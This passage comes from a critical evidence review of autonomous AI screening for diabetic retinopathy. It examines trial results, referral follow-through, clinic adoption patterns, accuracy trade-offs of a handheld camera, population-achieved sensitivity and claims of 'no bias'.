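The patients behind the 100% figure were already in the clinic, had agreed to join a study about eye exams and took the exam at the same visit, so they could hardly fail to complete it unless the camera failed. The result still matters because the exam is meant to remove the second appointment. But nearly everyone would presumably also have had a photograph taken for a human reader. Wolf and colleagues considered that comparison, but compared the AI with referral instead because referral is the standard of care. They acknowledge that future trials should compare autonomous AI with remote human reading.

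The trial also found that 16 of the 25 people in the AI group with a positive result (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% of the other group who went for their exam. But the 25 had just learned that they might have an eye disease, while the comparison group had only been told to get a checkup, so the higher rate is unsurprising. Of everyone randomized, 16 of 81 people in the AI group saw an eye care provider after a positive result, and 18 of 82 in the other group went for their exam, which is about the same share.

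Many of the positive results were also wrong. A retina specialist reviewed the AI's images because the FDA had not authorized the system for anyone under 22. Compared with the specialist's readings, the system had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. If it missed nobody, all 56 people with negative results were healthy. They made up 78.9% of the healthy people, so there were 71 healthy people in total. The other 15 had false positive results, which means 10 of the 25 positive results were correct. At least 6 of the 16 people who followed through therefore had no disease that the specialist could see. These numbers are approximate because one specialist reading the same photographs is a weak reference standard, on the lowest level of Abràmoff's own ranking.

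The best argument for the exam also comes from this arithmetic. The AI group contained about 10 people with disease, and the system found them. Randomization should have put a similar number in the comparison group, but none of the 18 who went for an exam had the disease, so the cases were probably among the 64 who never went. Even with 15 false alarms, 56 of the 81 people in the AI group needed no second appointment.

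### Did randomized trials show smaller disparities?

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a later article about a version of the system for a handheld camera. They write that randomized controlled trials (RCTs) "have already established" that autonomous exams reduce health disparities. They cite two studies, ACCESS and the one at the Johns Hopkins primary care clinics, but only ACCESS was randomized.

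ACCESS does not show a reduction in disparities either. Everyone in the AI group had an exam, so there could be no gap in that group. In the comparison group, about 10 of 32 Black participants and 6 of 42 white participants completed an exam. That difference could easily be chance, and the trial found no significant differences by race, income or education. Taken at face value, though, the figures mean that the AI exam raised completion more among white participants (by about 86 percentage points) than among Black participants (by about 69).

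Some 38% of Black participants had never had a diabetic eye exam before the study, compared with 7% of white participants. But when Wolf and colleagues adjusted for other factors, only time since diagnosis was still clearly related to having had an exam. Many of the people who had never had one had not had diabetes for long. Everyone assigned to the AI exam received it.

The claims in the original articles are more cautious than those in the later one. Wolf and colleagues write that autonomous exams "may mitigate" disparities, and Huang and colleagues call for a randomized trial to test whether the exam caused the improvement they saw. Abràmoff was an author of both, and he has a financial interest in the stronger claim. The randomized evidence supports only the narrower claim that young people at a diabetes clinic are far more likely to complete an exam on the spot than one that requires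 a referral. The evidence that disadvantaged patients gain more comes from the observational study.

### After a positive result

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, including ACCESS, of whether patients with a positive result go on to see a specialist. The reviewers, who have no connection to Abràmoff's company, found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to see a specialist after an AI exam as under the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the certainty of this evidence as low because the studies differed so much from one another.

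The table adds a large Tanzanian trial, published after their search, to the six.

| Country | AI system | Compared with | Follow-through with AI | Follow-through without | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (ACCESS) | IDx-DR | Referral without an earlier exam | 64% | 22% | 6 months |
| US | EyeArt | Referral without an earlier exam | 55.4% | 18.7% | 12 months |
| US | IDx-DR | Remote human reading | 35.5% | 12.0% | 90 days |
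| Rwanda | Cybersight AI | Result after human reading, 3–5 days later | 51.5% | 39.6% | 12 months |
| China | DeepDR | Human reading | 77.8% | 58.4% | 2 weeks |
| Thailand | ARDA | Human reading | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Not specified |
| Tanzania | SELENA+ | Human reading, result by phone weeks later | 35.9% | 18.2% | 8 weeks |

(Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group.)

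The two largest differences come from the studies that, like ACCESS, compared people with a positive result to people with only a routine referral. Where both groups had photographs taken, the gains were smaller, roughly 12 to 24 points. Several programs also changed more than who read the images. Staff in the EyeArt study phoned patients to schedule appointments, the Thai program sent text reminders, and the Chinese program gave patients a report with treatment advice.

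Rwanda's trial, known as RAIDERS, isolates the effect of speed best. AI read the photographs of 827 people, and the researchers randomized the 275 whose results called for a referral. One group got their results immediately, and the other got them only after a human had graded the images. The same software had selected everyone, so the groups were alike in a way that the groups in ACCESS were not. Patients who got immediate results were more likely to go to their referral appointments, by 12 percentage points, a difference that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, adds that these patients also went sooner, and that rural patients were more likely to go than urban ones.

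RAIDERS is independent of Abràmoff's company, but it tested Cybersight AI, and Orbis, the eye-care charity behind that software, describes the trial as its own study. Orbis's other Rwandan study, at four diabetes clinics in and around Kigali, found that over 99% of patients were satisfied with the AI exam and more than 63% preferred it to human graders. Orbis suggests that patients liked having the exam during their diabetes appointment because it saved them time and the cost of travel. That fits the access argument, but the study surveyed only people who were already at the clinic, so it cannot show how many others stayed away.

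The Tanzanian trial is larger, and charities paid for it. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) announced the results in October 2026, in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. The trial randomized 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those with disease serious enough to refer, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those who went after an AI exam did so after an average of 10.9 days, against 36.9 days for the others, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. (DR is diabetic retinopathy, and LMICs are low- and middle-income countries.)

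This comparison is fairer than the one in ACCESS. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) set out the plan for the trial in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Expert graders in the UK would decide who in either group truly needed a referral, so false positives could not inflate the result. Both groups received the same counseling script, but the AI group heard it face to face and the standard group heard it by phone, usually two to four weeks later. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of a quick result from that of a conversation in person. The standard group also had less time to act before the eight weeks ran out, which may account for part of the gap.

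Neither African trial used Abràmoff's system. The Tanzanian researchers chose SELENA+, made by the company EyRIS, because it was the only system that had regulatory approval, worked offline, worked with different cameras and had evidence from an African population. Any autonomous system can provide an immediate result, so the benefit of having one probably carries over to other software, but accuracy may not. A 2026 comparison of four commercial systems on Tanzanian patients found meaningful differences in how well they detected disease, as the International Centre for Eye Health reports in *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

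Follow-through nearly tripled in the only study of adults in the table that used IDx-DR, but the study compared two successive periods, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. It also counted only appointments at one university's eye institute. According to Leigh and colleagues, the system could not grade 35% of the images, which the clinics took without eye drops. In ACCESS it graded every patient's images, and in the 2018 pivotal trial, where staff could use drops, it gave a result for 96% of people. Patients whose images can't be graded still need another appointment, with the same journey and wait as before, so the access argument fails for them. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, an earlier meta-analysis, identifies missing data on ungradable images as a major limitation of the research.

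Patients who keep an appointment may still go untreated. Cleland and colleagues planned to record whether patients began the treatment that specialists recommended, but they designed the Tanzanian trial to measure attendance. The trial was too small to show whether AI exams lead to more treatment or better vision.

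## Which clinics adopt the system, and the trade of accuracy for reach

An autonomous exam helps only patients whose clinic has the system, and American clinics in richer areas have been quicker to use medical AI. Abràmoff takes this finding from a national study in which researchers searched 16 billion insurance claims from January 2015 to June 2023 for the codes clinics use to bill for AI. They found 16 AI procedures, most of them barely used. Only two had more than 10,000 claims: an analysis of heart scans and the diabetic eye exam, which had 15,097 after its code took effect in 2021.

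The researchers then compared the ZIP codes where clinics had billed for AI with other ZIP codes.

| ZIP codes | Median household income above $100,000 | In a metropolitan area |
|---|---|---|
| With claims for AI | 32% | 89% |
| In a random sample of all claims | 17% | 87% |
| All in the US | 10% | 41% |

AI was also more common in places with academic hospitals. The random sample is the fairer comparison because city clinics bill for most care of any kind. In that comparison, the urban difference nearly disappears, but the income difference remains large.

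The study is weaker evidence about Abràmoff's own system. Its percentages combine all 16 procedures, which may spread very differently from one another. Medicare paid about $930 for the heart-scan analysis, for example, and about $45 for an eye exam. The claims also came mostly from commercial insurers covering people under 65, so the data would largely miss a clinic whose patients are on Medicaid.

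Data on the eye exam alone show a different pattern. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis by Shah and colleagues of nearly 5 million people with diabetes at 62 US healthcare organizations. Almost half of those who had an AI eye exam were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other eye imaging. More than 80% of the AI group lived in the South, so a few large health systems there may account for much of this difference. Still, the figures suggest that adoption is not limited to rich suburbs.

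In the same analysis, only 0.09% of patients with diabetes had an AI exam. The yearly rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while the use of photographs read remotely by a person nearly tripled. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics have Abràmoff's system. That figure does not show how many of the clinics serve poor patients, or how often they use the system.

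### Adoption bias and the handheld camera

Abràmoff calls the slower uptake by clinics that serve poor, rural or minority patients "adoption bias", which fits his broad definition of bias. In their 2024 article, Abràmoff and colleagues used the lifecycle framework to look for its cause. They concluded that the tabletop system often costs too much, takes up too much room and makes too much work for clinics with few resources.

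Their remedy is LumineticsGo, a version of the software for a cheaper handheld camera, the RetinaVue 700. The camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, and its pictures have less contrast and show a smaller area of the retina. Thousands of clinics already had the camera but sent its pictures to human readers. Baxter, which makes the camera, announced a partnership with Digital Diagnostics in March 2022 (Baxter, 2022).

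The trial enrolled 626 adults with diabetes but no diagnosed retinopathy at eight US primary care sites in 2023. The operators had two hours of training. Digital Diagnostics paid for the trial, and at least one author was affiliated with Baxter. As in 2018, an outside firm managed the data and kept the sponsor away from the locked software. The article states that the trial was registered before it began, but gives March 3 as the start of enrollment and March 29 as the date of registration.

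The Wisconsin readers again supplied the reference standard, using wide photographs and retinal scans. This table compares the handheld's per-person results with those from the 2018 trial.

| Measure | Tabletop system | Handheld system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.5% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 82.2% |
| Diagnosability | 96.1% | 95.8% |

Abràmoff and his co-authors describe this as a successful "non-inferiority" trial. The trial did not compare the handheld with the tabletop system, so the term does not mean here that the handheld was about as good. The trial tested whether the handheld's sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 77.5%, and the handheld passed both tests. Those limits were based on targets of 80% for each measure, which were lower than the targets used in 2018. The handheld's estimates fall short of the 2018 targets.

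The handheld missed 14 of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease. Twelve of these had macular edema, which is hard to see in a flat photograph. Abràmoff and colleagues write that none of the 14 eyes needed immediate treatment, partly because the swelling was slight. This is hard to check because they give three different average retinal thicknesses for the missed eyes (250, 277 and 307 micrometers), which cannot all be right. The system may still catch a patient with a missed eye by flagging the other eye.

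The camera seems to be the main cause of the misses. When the Wisconsin experts graded the same handheld pictures, they missed all 14 eyes and nine more. Their sensitivity per eye was 67.2%, compared with 79.6% for the AI. The AI also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 88.4% compared with the experts' 99.8%. The article leaves this out when it concludes that the AI outperforms the most experienced experts. Adding sensitivity to specificity gives 167.0 for the experts and 168.0 for the AI, so most of the AI's advantage in finding disease may come from a lower threshold for calling an eye diseased.

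### Regulatory status and a rival

Digital Diagnostics and Baxter expected FDA clearance for the pairing in 2023, according to Fierce Biotech's *Baxter taps Digital Diagnostics' diabetic retinopathy AI*. As of August 2026, Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*, a listing of the FDA's decisions on such devices, had eight entries and none for LumineticsGo. Digital Diagnostics' latest clearance in the listing dates from June 2022, before the handheld trial began. The newest entry is for a competitor's system, iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared in July 2026.

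Clinics can already buy a different autonomous system, AEYE-DS, with a handheld camera. The FDA cleared one version for this use in 2024. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* gives the maker's figures of 92–93% sensitivity, 89–94% specificity and a result for over 99% of patients.

These numbers look much better than LumineticsGo's, but the reference standards differ. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes the AEYE-DS trials as a comparison with expert review at a reading center. In the LumineticsGo trial, changing only the standard, to experts who saw just the handheld pictures, raised the system's sensitivity per eye from 79.6% to 97.3%. Only a trial of both systems on the same patients could show which is better.

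### How many more patients would make up for lower accuracy?

Abràmoff's case for the handheld depends on population-achieved sensitivity (PAS), the share of all diseased people in a population whom the test identifies. The full formula divides the cases found by all the cases that exist:

PAS = (s × d × c × p₁) / (c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₂)

Here s is sensitivity, d is diagnosability and c is access, the share of people who can get the exam. The other two terms are the prevalence of disease among people with access (p₁) and without it (p₂). If prevalence is the same in both groups, the bottom of the fraction becomes p₁, which cancels out and leaves a simple product:

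PAS ≈ sensitivity × diagnosability × access

Abràmoff and colleagues assume a prevalence of 20% in both groups. If disease is more common among people without access, as they think likely, the true figure is lower for either system.

Nobody knows the access term for a product that is not yet on sale. They avoid the problem by asking how much more access the handheld would need to find as many cases as the tabletop system. Setting the two products equal gives the break-even ratio:

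(0.872 × 0.961) / (0.815 × 0.958) ≈ 1.07

The handheld therefore does better overall if it reaches at least 7% more people (95% confidence interval, 2% to 15%). The interval accounts for chance variation within the trials but not for differences between them, such as how many of the people analyzed had disease, which was 39% in the handheld trial and about 24% in the 2018 trial.

Suppose a region has 10,000 people with diabetes, of whom 20% have eye disease. The tabletop system reaches 10% of them, and the handheld would reach 20%.

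| Outcome | Tabletop, 10% access | Handheld, 20% access |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Diseased people examined | 200 | 400 |
| Cases found | 168 | 312 |
| False alarms | 71 | 273 |
| People without a result | 39 | 84 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 70% | 53% |
| PAS | 8.4% | 15.6% |

The handheld finds 144 more cases but also produces 202 more false alarms, which don't affect PAS because the formula doesn't include specificity. At the break-even access of 10.7%, the handheld and tabletop systems would have the same PAS and find the same 168 cases, but the handheld would raise about 146 false alarms, compared with 71 for the tabletop. For a rural patient, a false alarm can mean a day of travel and lost wages, and it takes up a specialist appointment that someone with disease may need.

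PAS also does not show who benefits. Half of the 10,000 people might be well off and half poor, with the tabletop system reaching 15% of the well-off and 5% of the poor. If the handheld raised access to 35% among the well-off and left it at 5% among the poor, overall PAS would rise from 8.4% to 15.6%. But PAS among the poor would fall from 4.2% to 3.9%, because they would have the same access to a less accurate test. Developers could detect this by calculating PAS separately for each group.

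Abràmoff and colleagues expect the handheld to pass the 7% threshold easily. They reason that many hundreds of clinics have the tabletop system and many thousands have the handheld camera. Yet patients at the clinics with the handheld camera can already have their eyes photographed and the images graded by a human. Adding AI would make the grading faster and perhaps more sensitive, but it would not extend eye exams to people who had none. The relevant number is how many clinics without any camera would buy one because of LumineticsGo, which the trial did not measure.

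The article is also inconsistent about when the researchers chose this analysis. It lists PAS and the break-even ratio among the post hoc analyses, "not preregistered", but later describes them as prespecified. The later description may mean only that Abràmoff had defined PAS in earlier work. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the greater risk is that the researchers chose a favorable measure, not that they adjusted the numbers. PAS counts the handheld's 5.7-point loss in sensitivity but not its larger 8.5-point loss in specificity.

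### What a finding of "no bias" can establish

The abstract states that the trial identified "no racial, ethnic or sex bias", based on tests that found no statistically significant differences in accuracy per eye. Some results were close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-values for the difference between men and women were 0.066 for sensitivity and 0.057 for specificity, and the p-value for Hispanic patients' sensitivity was 0.090. The article does not give the sensitivity for each group, so readers cannot judge how large the differences were.

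As in 2018, the trial may have been too small to detect anything but a large difference. The analysis included 98 Black participants. If disease was as common among them as in the whole sample, about 38 had it. With so few, the estimated gap in sensitivity between Black and other patients would have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, so the system could miss disease considerably more often in Black patients without the trial detecting the difference.

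Abràmoff and colleagues note that they did not correct for the number of tests, and that doing so would make the differences even less significant. That correction guards against finding differences that aren't there, so it makes the test easier to pass when the aim is to show that groups are treated equally. It would be better to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and enroll enough people to rule out anything larger. The trial already used this kind of reasoning for overall accuracy.

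The accuracy tests also leave out people without usable data. Of the 619 participants who completed the trial, 52 were missing from the main analysis. Their average age was 60, compared with 54 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Black participants made up 25.0% of the 52 and 17.3% of those analyzed. That difference could easily be due to chance because the numbers are so small, but the 2018 trial had a similar but larger one. The AI gave a result for 95.8% of participants, so at most about half of the 52 can be people for whom it gave none, and the article does not break down that smaller group by race.

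### Unusable images in ordinary clinics

Outside trials, failed images may matter more than the difference between the two cameras. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, used grant money to install AI cameras in 20 clinics over three years. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that the clinics performed just over 4,000 exams and that 72% were diagnosable, so more than 1,100 produced no result. She does not clearly identify the product, and clinics may differ in how often they use eye drops.

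If other clinics have similar trouble, the effect on PAS would be large. If diagnosability fell from 96% to 72%, a program would have to examine a third more people to find the same number of cases, while switching from the tabletop camera to the handheld requires examining only 7% more. The break-even calculation therefore holds only if both cameras produce usable images as reliably in daily practice as they did in the trials. A camera that is easier to use might produce them more reliably than the tabletop one, which would favor Abràmoff's plan.

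These failures probably don't affect all patients equally. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, call ungradable images "a central equity issue". Cataracts, small pupils and old age make photographs harder to take, and they may be more common in groups that already have trouble getting care. Chen and Chen recommend that programs publish failure rates by clinic, camera, age, race and deprivation, and decide in advance what happens after a failure. LumineticsGo refers patients whose images can't be graded to an eye care provider, so they still need a second appointment.

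### Staff, payment and quality ratings

A cheaper camera removes only one obstacle to adoption. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023), written by four Digital Diagnostics employees, describes a year with the tabletop system at four health centers. Monthly exams across all four rose from 89 to 174. One center went from 8 exams a month to 95 within three months of finding a "clinical champion", a senior clinician who promoted the system, and another went from 16 to 79. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have helped. Staff also had to identify patients who were due, fit the exam into the visit and arrange referrals. The better-staffed centers had nurses or a dedicated team to find and call these patients, while the smallest relied on medical assistants to spot them when taking their blood pressure.

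At the national Medicare rate of $45.36 in 2021, the average center in that study would have earned about $2,000 a month from the exams, which had to cover the camera, the software and the staff's time. The Massachusetts clinics averaged about 200 exams each over the whole program, or about $9,000 at the same rate, though some had their camera for much less than three years. Each had at least 500 patients with diabetes, so low demand probably didn't limit the number of exams.

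Grayson Armstrong, who presented the Massachusetts results, similarly says in Steinzor and Armstrong (2026), *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*, that many AI tools are expensive and that understaffed clinics lack the time to take the pictures. He also warns that putting a camera in a primary care office will fail if there is no eye specialist to refer patients to, which is a particular problem for rural programs. Handheld cameras suit mobile units and small clinics, but they don't relieve the shortage of specialists nearby, and a test with more false alarms increases the demand for those specialists.

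Insurers' quality ratings give clinics another reason to offer the exam. Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* page advertises that the system closes a "care gap" in the quality measures that health plans report. In 2025 the federal agency that runs Medicare proposed dropping the diabetic eye exam from its ratings of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. It kept the measure after objections, as Mousazadeh, VanNasdale and Ramchandran (2026) recount in *Retaining Diabetic Eye Exams in Medicare Advantage Star Ratings*. They support the decision but offer no evidence that the rating by itself raises exam rates. The rating also doesn't directly help clinics whose patients are uninsured or on Medicaid, which are the clinics that adoption bias concerns.

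### A weaker test or none

Under Abràmoff's plan, clinics with poor patients would tend to get the handheld, while richer ones could keep the more accurate tabletop system. That looks like giving a second-class exam to people who already get worse care. Abràmoff and colleagues reply that the handheld should be compared with no regular exam, which is what most of these patients have now, rather than with the tabletop system. They also repeat that eye doctors miss much of the disease when they examine patients in person.

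The reply is a good one for patients who would otherwise go untested, but it is somewhat overstated because the article supports it with the strict five-year figure of 15.3%. An inaccurate test can also cause harm that going untested would not. A patient who is told that the system found no disease may wait a year and ignore early symptoms. Repeating the exam may not help much, because a lesion outside the camera's view this year could still be outside it next year.

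Chen and Chen cite economic research in which the most accurate model was not always the most cost-effective. The best balance depended on how common the disease was, what missed cases and false alarms cost, and how many patients the local specialists could treat. By that reasoning, the handheld makes most sense for a clinic where few patients get an exam and a specialist has room for the referrals. A clinic that already uses the tabletop system would gain much less. If it switched to save money, its patients would get a less accurate exam without any new patients being reached.
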